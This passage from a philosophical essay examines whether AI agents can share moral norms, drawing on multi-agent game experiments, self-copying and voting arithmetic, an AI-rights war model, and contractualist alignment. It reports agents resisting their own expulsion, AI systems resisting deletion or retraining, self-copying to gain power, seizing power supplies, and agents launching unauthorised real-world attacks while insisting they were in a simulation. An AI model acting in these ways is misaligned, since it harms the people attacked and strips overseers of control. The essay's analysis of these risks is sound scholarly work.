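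In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models tended to cooperate in two games where the players' interests were partly opposed, although this depended on the model and the prompt. In one of the games, competing firms decide how much to produce. They can cooperate by producing less, which raises the price their customers pay. Agents can therefore deal fairly with one another at the expense of others, like Hume's gang of robbers.

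Even when interests clash, cooperation alone does not show that a group has a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out that agents may contribute to a common fund because they share expectations about it, because they gain by contributing, or because they are copying one another. They therefore asked the agents about their expectations.

Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 units and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally within the group. An agent that put in one unit got back 0.4, so it lost 0.6 while the other three gained 1.2 in total. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 16. If one kept its 10 units and the others contributed everything, it finished with 22 and the others with 12 each.

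After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The answers to both questions converged over time, though agents agreed more about what was typical. In three of the four models, agents that had contributed less than they called acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round. The agents also rated one another. Those that contributed little got worse ratings and had less chance of starting a group later, which is a mild form of enforcement.

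This is better evidence of a norm than cooperation alone. But asking the questions raised the average contribution by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model, and each agent saw its earlier answers before deciding again. Some agents may have been trying to be consistent with those answers rather than to follow a shared rule.

### A fishery with its own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own rules. Five agents shared a version of the GovSim fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each catch doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, and any agent that ran out of fish and savings dropped out for good. The agents could propose laws in the form of short programs, preview each law's effects, and vote on it. A law that won a majority took effect and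 stayed in force.

Rehm ran each condition 40 times, using eight models. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Fishery | Catch the lake could sustain per round | Catch that five agents needed | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | Fell to 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | Fell to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

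Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Laws made no clear difference when fish were scarce.

In the smallest fishery, 28 units would feed four agents but not five, so unless the group had saved enough, someone had to leave or starve. The agents often proposed expelling a member but hardly ever voted for it. Across all three fisheries, only 1.6% of proposals whose preview identified the victim passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Rehm then put the same expulsion law to the vote in different forms. It won 8% of the votes when the preview showed who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

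When Rehm gave each group a treasury of 100 units at the start, 11 of the 40 groups in the smallest fishery survived, and ten of these kept all five members. The agents had passed laws to share out the treasury. So, as in Hume's account of justice, rules that respected everyone's claims worked when goods were scarce but not hopelessly so.

Rehm's experiment comes closest of all these to a group managing its own conflicts by its own rules. A limit on catches gives some weight to what each agent needs. But the agents' rules resemble laws more than morals, because a majority can pass them and the software carries out transfers and expulsions whether or not the agents concerned agree. Muralidharan and colleagues' agents were more like people with a morality but no police, since only expectations and ratings held them to a standard.

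### Whose values are they?

On the conflict account, only agents with values can have a morality, and it is doubtful whether artificial agents have any values. Danielson's programs do not want their payoffs, and nothing goes badly for a program that gets 0 instead of 5. The programs therefore have no conflict of values, though their tournaments show how rules would work among beings who cared about the outcome.

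Agents that run on language models at least behave as if some things mattered to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six such agents memory, email accounts and control of their own computers for two weeks. The paper uses the word "values" only for the tendencies and limits that come from the model's developer and the agent's owner. People started most of what the agents did. The agents rarely used the tools that would have let them keep working on their own, even when their owners told them to act independently.

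One can reply that people also get their values from somewhere, mainly their genes and upbringing. That seems right, and the origin of a value makes no difference in a conflict account. But it matters whether the value lasts, because a rule about the well would be of little use if the shepherd wanted sheep one day and not the next.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 4,335 tasks in which two values conflicted. Agents based on 14 different models had similar priorities, and privacy ranked among the bottom two everyday values for all 14. But the priorities shifted with the software around the model, and shifted even more when the researchers added instructions meant to change them. In Rehm's experiments, adding one sentence could raise an agent's support for its own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%, a larger change than persuasion usually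 produces in people.

Perhaps the party to a conflict is the whole agent, including its instructions and memory, rather than the model alone. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use an agent to negotiate the rent, and both agents run on the same model. The agents may have identical general priorities, but one aims for a high rent and the other for a low one. Like Charles V and Francis I, they have agent-relative goals that cannot both be achieved.

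In this example, though, the conflict is really between the landlord and the tenant. If they settled, their agents would have nothing left to argue about. The agents in Rehm's fishery represented no one else. In seven of the eight models, they were more likely to approve a removal law they had proposed when it would remove another agent than when it would remove them. One model approved its own bills 85% of the time when they removed someone else and 3% when they removed it. This is some evidence of an agent acting to protect something on its own behalf, but it is weak evidence of a lasting value, because one sentence could largely reverse such behaviour.

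### Imitation

Language models are trained on a lot of text about overfishing, fair shares and Tit for Tat. When they limit their catch in a simulated fishery, they may only be continuing a familiar story. If so, they are applying a human morality rather than maintaining one of their own.

If artificial agents copy their moral rules from humans, that alone does not show that they lack a morality, since children also learn morality by copying their parents. On a conflict account, copied rules are as good as invented ones if they manage the conflicts of those who follow them. Imitation would be a more serious fault on Kant's view, because an action has moral worth only if the agent does it out of respect for the moral law.

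Imitation makes the experiments harder to interpret, because agents that copy human solutions may be unable to resolve a conflict unlike any that people have written about. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner included the Coin Game partly because its strategies are much less common in training data than Tit for Tat. Honest agents were not competitive in that game, although the researchers think this may be because good strategies for it are harder to program. A more informative test would use a conflict that only artificial agents could have, such as which of two agents should lose its memories when storage runs out.

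### Consciousness and answerability

None of these experiments tests whether the agents are conscious. For a utilitarian, if an agent can't feel anything, its conflicts with other agents matter only through their effects on beings that can.

Whether consciousness matters on a conflict account depends on what it takes to care about something. If caring means steadily acting to protect a thing and giving up other things for it, an unconscious agent could care. If caring requires feeling, unconscious agents have no values, and their rules would coordinate their behaviour without managing any conflict of values. Defenders of conflict accounts have rarely had to choose between these views, because they were thinking about people.

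A *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged, and a *moral agent* is a being that can follow moral rules and be answerable for breaking them. Unconscious agents might follow a code among themselves, and so have a morality in the descriptive sense, even if none of them is a moral patient and breaking the code wrongs nobody.

Shapira and colleagues avoid the question of moral agency by using "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions. Many philosophers would go further and deny that a program can deserve blame, since it did not choose its code or its training. A conflict account does not require that anyone deserve blame, only that breaking a rule have consequences. An agent that loses partners after cheating has a reason to stop, whether or not it deserves to lose them. A contractualist account requires more, because the parties must be able to justify their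 conduct to one another. Language models can easily produce justifications, but it is hard to know whether the reasons they give are the ones they acted on.

Even the weaker requirement is difficult to meet if others cannot tell who broke the rule. A villager who takes water at night is the same person the next morning, but an agent's owner can erase its memory, copy it a hundred times or restart it under another name. It is unclear which of the copies should lose their partners. Agents could refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a long record, but this would also shut out honest newcomers. Otherwise someone has to keep a register of which agent is which, and at present only the owners or the platform could do that.

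## Rules between humans and AI systems

People in liberal societies already disagree about a great deal. Many think it wrong to eat insects or to have several sexual partners, while others do these things. Liberal law mostly leaves such questions to individuals. It enforces a smaller set of rules, against things like violence, theft and fraud, that keep the peace among people who disagree about the rest.

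One argument from online discussions of AI is that such rules would suit any agent that lived among others and had no more power than an ordinary citizen, whatever it valued. Suppose an AI system wanted only to sort pebbles into heaps, like Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters. It could take a job, rent a warehouse and fill it with heaps of thirteen. It would be too weak to make anyone else sort pebbles, so it would have reason to accept rules that stopped it from trying and also stopped other people from scattering its heaps. A religious minority has much the same reason to accept such rules.

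The argument suits a conflict account, because agents would share a way of handling disagreements while keeping their own values. Its weak point is the condition about power. The person who made the argument pointed out that an AI system might escape this condition by making money, buying computers and running more copies of itself, each of which could earn more money and perhaps vote. A critic objected that the argument implies people behave well only because they have to. That is a fair point about people, most of whom have some liking for cooperation, but an AI system might have none.

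### A thousand copies

Suppose a community gives one vote to every person and every AI system. One AI system joins and then makes a thousand copies of itself.

| People in the community | AI share of the vote before copying | AI share after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

In a vote among a million people, a thousand copies of an AI system would hardly matter. But copies can make more copies, and if their number doubled every month, the copies of a single system would outnumber the people in twenty months. Human families also grow, but slowly, and children often vote differently from their parents.

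Dividing goods equally also becomes a problem when AI systems can copy themselves. If a hundred villagers and one AI system share a hundred buckets of well water equally, the villagers get 99 buckets between them. If the AI system then makes 1,000 copies of itself, the villagers get about nine. Bargaining doesn't help if each copy counts as a separate party. Under Nash's bargaining rule, one human and one AI system who value every bucket equally, and would get nothing without an agreement, take half the water each. With 1,001 AI systems bargaining, the human gets about 0.1% of it.

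The community could give all the copies a single share. If they want exactly what the original wants, they have no conflicts among themselves, so a conflict account might treat them as one party. But a million people who agreed about everything would still get a vote each, because the result affects each of their lives. The same may be true of the copies, depending on whether each of them can be wronged. The copies could also come to want different things after a year in different jobs, especially if each wanted to be the one that kept running.

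It might be better to require a system that copies itself to divide its own share with the copies. The 1,001 systems would then have one vote between them, so copying would bring no extra votes. Each copy would still count for something, but very little, through no fault of its own. The rule would not stop the copies from getting rich, since a thousand workers who never sleep can earn a lot. Another participant doubted that money brings much power, because the most powerful politicians are seldom the richest people. But few rich people can buy a workforce that shares all their aims, as a system's copies might.

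### Trading with a machine that wants something else

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) looks for rules that could work without equal citizenship. It considers AI systems that have different goals from ours and might, but would not certainly, win a fight with humanity. The law now treats an AI system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it. This gives the system a reason to resist, and people who expect it to resist have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, as companies can.

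In the model, humans and AI systems are two players. Humans "attack" by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. AI systems "attack" by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. In the table, the AI systems' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

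These are the payoffs of the two neighbours at the well, multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack unless something changes the game.

The payoffs depend on four assumptions: the winner can use resources that the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than an attack by one side. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

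They first test a ban on deleting AI systems or changing their goals. Owners could still make the systems work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. Suppose an obedient AI system then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI system would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, so neither side has reason to change course. But this result is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would rather leave the AI system alone and collect 3,000, but it would then attack them. A promise of better treatment is also hard to believe, because every improvement leaves humans with less.

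A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A court can enforce a small contract, though, such as one that exchanges a vaccine formula for computing time. In the model, each such exchange gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Trade is then the best choice for each side as long as it expects the other to trade too.

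If it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking. Let *p* be the AI system's estimate of the chance that humans will attack, and *T* the total it would earn from peaceful trade. Trading is better for it when

> (1 − p) × T > 1,000 × p + 5,000 × (1 − p)

If *T* is 5,001, the AI system has to be almost certain of peace, with *p* below one in a thousand. If *T* is 6,000, *p* can be anything below a half, and if *T* is 10,000, anything below five-sixths. So the contracts make peace much safer if both sides expect long and profitable trade, but hardly safer if they expect it to be short. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still easily dominate AI systems, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

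They ignore that the parties may value future gains less than present ones, and say that including this would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. This is too optimistic. Suppose that after each exchange there is a chance *q* that trade ends for good. The expected total is then 3/*q*, which is more than 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. If *q* is 0.1%, the expected total is 3,000, however willing the parties are to continue. These numbers are illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would raise the total. But AI systems change so fast that either side could reasonably fear the other will soon have no use for it.

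The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, regardless of what it earned before. If the attacker could keep its earlier earnings, it would compare 5,000 only with future trade, and a long history of profitable exchange would give it no reason to hold back.

### Would humans have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein's result also requires that AI systems keep wanting something from humans. They argue that this is possible even if AI systems become better than humans at everything. For example, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she still pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

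An AI system that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers, but human safety would depend on which resource the system was short of. If a shortage of computer chips limited how many primes it could find, it would gain by using its chips to find primes and leaving the maintenance to humans, who don't need such chips to live. If it were short of energy, it would lose by employing humans, because they use energy and are worse at the work. Salib and Goldstein conclude that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

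There is some evidence that trade makes human groups more peaceful. In an experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, human groups have roughly similar abilities, and none can manufacture replacements for its trading partners.

One objection is that an AI system could trade peacefully until it was rich and then attack from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, such a system would also attack if it lacked the rights, so granting them at worst delays the war. They concede that a later war could be harder for humans to win. They would therefore give AI systems duties along with the rights, such as disclosing how they use their computing power and not improving themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems a right to privacy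 or a right to copy themselves without supervision. They leave open whether AI systems should vote, but note that foreign companies can enforce contracts without voting.

These limits deal with the copying problem by giving up the equality that caused it. An AI system would have the standing of a closely supervised foreign company, not a fellow citizen. Contracts with it would still give some weight to what it wants, as the strong thesis requires. But each side would have a reason to keep them only while it needed the other, and humans with nothing left to offer would be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

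### Machines that estimate an agreement

Developers generally hope to avoid such bargaining by building AI systems that act on human values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can never fully succeed, partly because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them. The paper also considers machines that could choose their own moral standards and be held responsible for following them, but it finds no guarantee that they would choose ours.

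Contractualist approaches to AI try to work with human disagreement instead of first settling it. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should do what the people it affects would agree to under ideal conditions. Working this out in full takes too much time and computing power, so the system should often use a shortcut. It can have people negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, or simulate their negotiation, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement.

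Suppose a town bans noise after ten at night, and everyone on one street has agreed to a loud New Year's Eve party. A police officer who knows only about the ban would stop the party. An AI system that had information about the agreement, and treated the ban as representing what neighbours would normally agree to, could allow an exception.

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by multiplying everyone's gains from it, as Nash did. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

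> (product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method)

At the well, for example, the system could apply a simple rule of equal shares, which gives a product of 0.354. If it simulated a negotiation instead, the result under Nash's rule would give the shepherd two-thirds of the water, with a product of 0.385. The simulation is worth running only if the penalty for the extra computation is less than the difference between the two products, about 0.031.

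But if we multiply all the gardener's utilities by ten, the difference between the products becomes 0.31, and the system may then run the simulation even though nobody's preferences have changed. This rescaling doesn't affect Nash's own rule. The problem arises when we subtract a cost, which must be in the same unit as the product. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

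They also tested whether four language models could use these methods. They wrote 240 cases, such as one where an AI system has to decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague to ask. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models that first chose between the two methods fell somewhere in the middle.

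The researchers themselves decided which answers were correct, by the standard of the ideal agreement. A high score therefore shows that a model can reason the way they wanted, which is useful, but it doesn't show that real people would accept the result. If the system misjudges what the colleague would agree to, it has opened a file that its owner wanted to keep closed.

Levine and colleagues call their approach contractualist, but they describe agreements that self-interested people would join because they gain by it. This is closer to Gauthier's contractarianism than to Scanlon's contractualism. They exclude deception, manipulation and coercion, but Nash's rule would still favour people with better alternatives to an agreement. They accept that another standard, such as Scanlon's, could replace Nash's rule.

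### A mediator takes no water

A system of this kind applies a human morality, like a mediator who works out how the shepherd and the gardener should share the well but takes no water herself. The formula includes the cost of the system's computing, but whoever runs the system bears that cost. Nothing in the formula represents what the system itself wants, so the system could follow the method perfectly without any values of its own. It also has no way to refuse. If it objected to the agreement it had worked out, its developers would probably treat the objection as a fault and retrain it.

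We could turn the calculation into a bargain by adding the AI system's own gains to the product. The mathematics is easy, but somebody would have to decide what the system's fallback is, which might be deletion, and whether a thousand copies should count as one party or a thousand. Levine and colleagues mention that an AI system's decisions can affect other AI agents, but if those agents only represent people, the conflict is still between the people.

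The difference matters if AI systems have values that conflict with ours. A mediator's advice can be fair to the two neighbours but ignore a thirsty third party. Salib and Goldstein's contracts treat AI systems as parties but protect humans only while trade is worthwhile. Levine and colleagues' method could protect people who have nothing to trade if its developers chose a standard that did so, but it makes no provision for the AI system.

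### Knowing a rule and following it

Both proposals need AI systems that follow the rules. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

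In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. A model may do this because it misjudges its situation, because it doesn't care about the harm, or both.

In an incident that Anthropic assessed, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that expects every situation to be a test may dismiss evidence that the people it could harm are real. Mythos 5's mistake would then be partly factual, but it was also suspiciously convenient, because it removed an objection to finishing the task. Anthropic describes the model's conduct as both mistaken and reckless.

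The problem affects more than one company. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

These findings weaken the case for relying on Levine and colleagues' test. The models they tested answered questions about cases described to them, and a model could answer every question correctly and still act otherwise in the middle of a long task, just as people's stated morals are often a poor guide to what they do. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, fines and lost contracts could restrain even an agent with no moral judgment. But their model assumes that agents understand their situation and respond rationally to it, and an agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to fear a fine.

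A code won't manage many conflicts if one party can recite it but doesn't follow it. People can check conduct directly by watching what AI systems do in realistic settings, and they can limit the damage the systems could cause. Both precautions are worth taking even if people never agree on what the systems value.

### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Some writers hope that norms could hold even among beings who have almost nothing in common. The AI researcher Andrew Critch considers civilisations so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Each could still try to work out which norms the others would accept, and follow those norms because it expected the others to reason similarly. This reasoning resembles that of the programs that cooperate after finding a proof about each other, and Critch draws on related mathematics. A civilisation might need only a general argument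 about what such beings could accept, not a detailed simulation of them. Critch thinks human moral philosophy has been a rough attempt at such an argument.

He suggests that the most widely accepted norms would concern respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means asking for consent before crossing it. "Ask before you enter my home" is therefore a better candidate for such a norm than "keep up with this season's fashions". By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth.

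The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related proposal in a 2024 paper on AI. He thinks there may be a "cosmic host" of very powerful beings elsewhere, perhaps advanced civilisations or their AI systems, whose preferences or agreements amount to norms for the cosmos. If so, humans may have moral and selfish reasons to build AI systems that respect those norms, even where they differ from our own.

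Both proposals assume that other civilisations exist and that we can learn something about their norms without observing them. Critch's proposal also requires many of them to think about the same question, reach similar answers and act on those answers, although nobody can reward or punish them for it. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest might see no reason to take part. Bostrom's proposal gives the strong a larger role, which helps explain why their norms would matter to us. It also gives us less reason to expect those norms to be fair, because an agreement among the powerful could give newcomers as little as Rich offered Poor.

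Critch does not expect AI systems to discover such norms and obey them automatically, and he notes that humans often fail to respect one another's boundaries. Even if both sides accepted a norm of consent, they would still have to agree on where the boundaries were. The norm would presumably forbid an AI system from copying itself onto other people's computers without asking. It might also forbid people from retraining an AI system that objected. Salib and Goldstein count such retraining as an attack, while developers regard it as ordinary maintenance. Humans would need a reason to apply the norm to only one side, such as that AI systems have no values for a boundary to protect.
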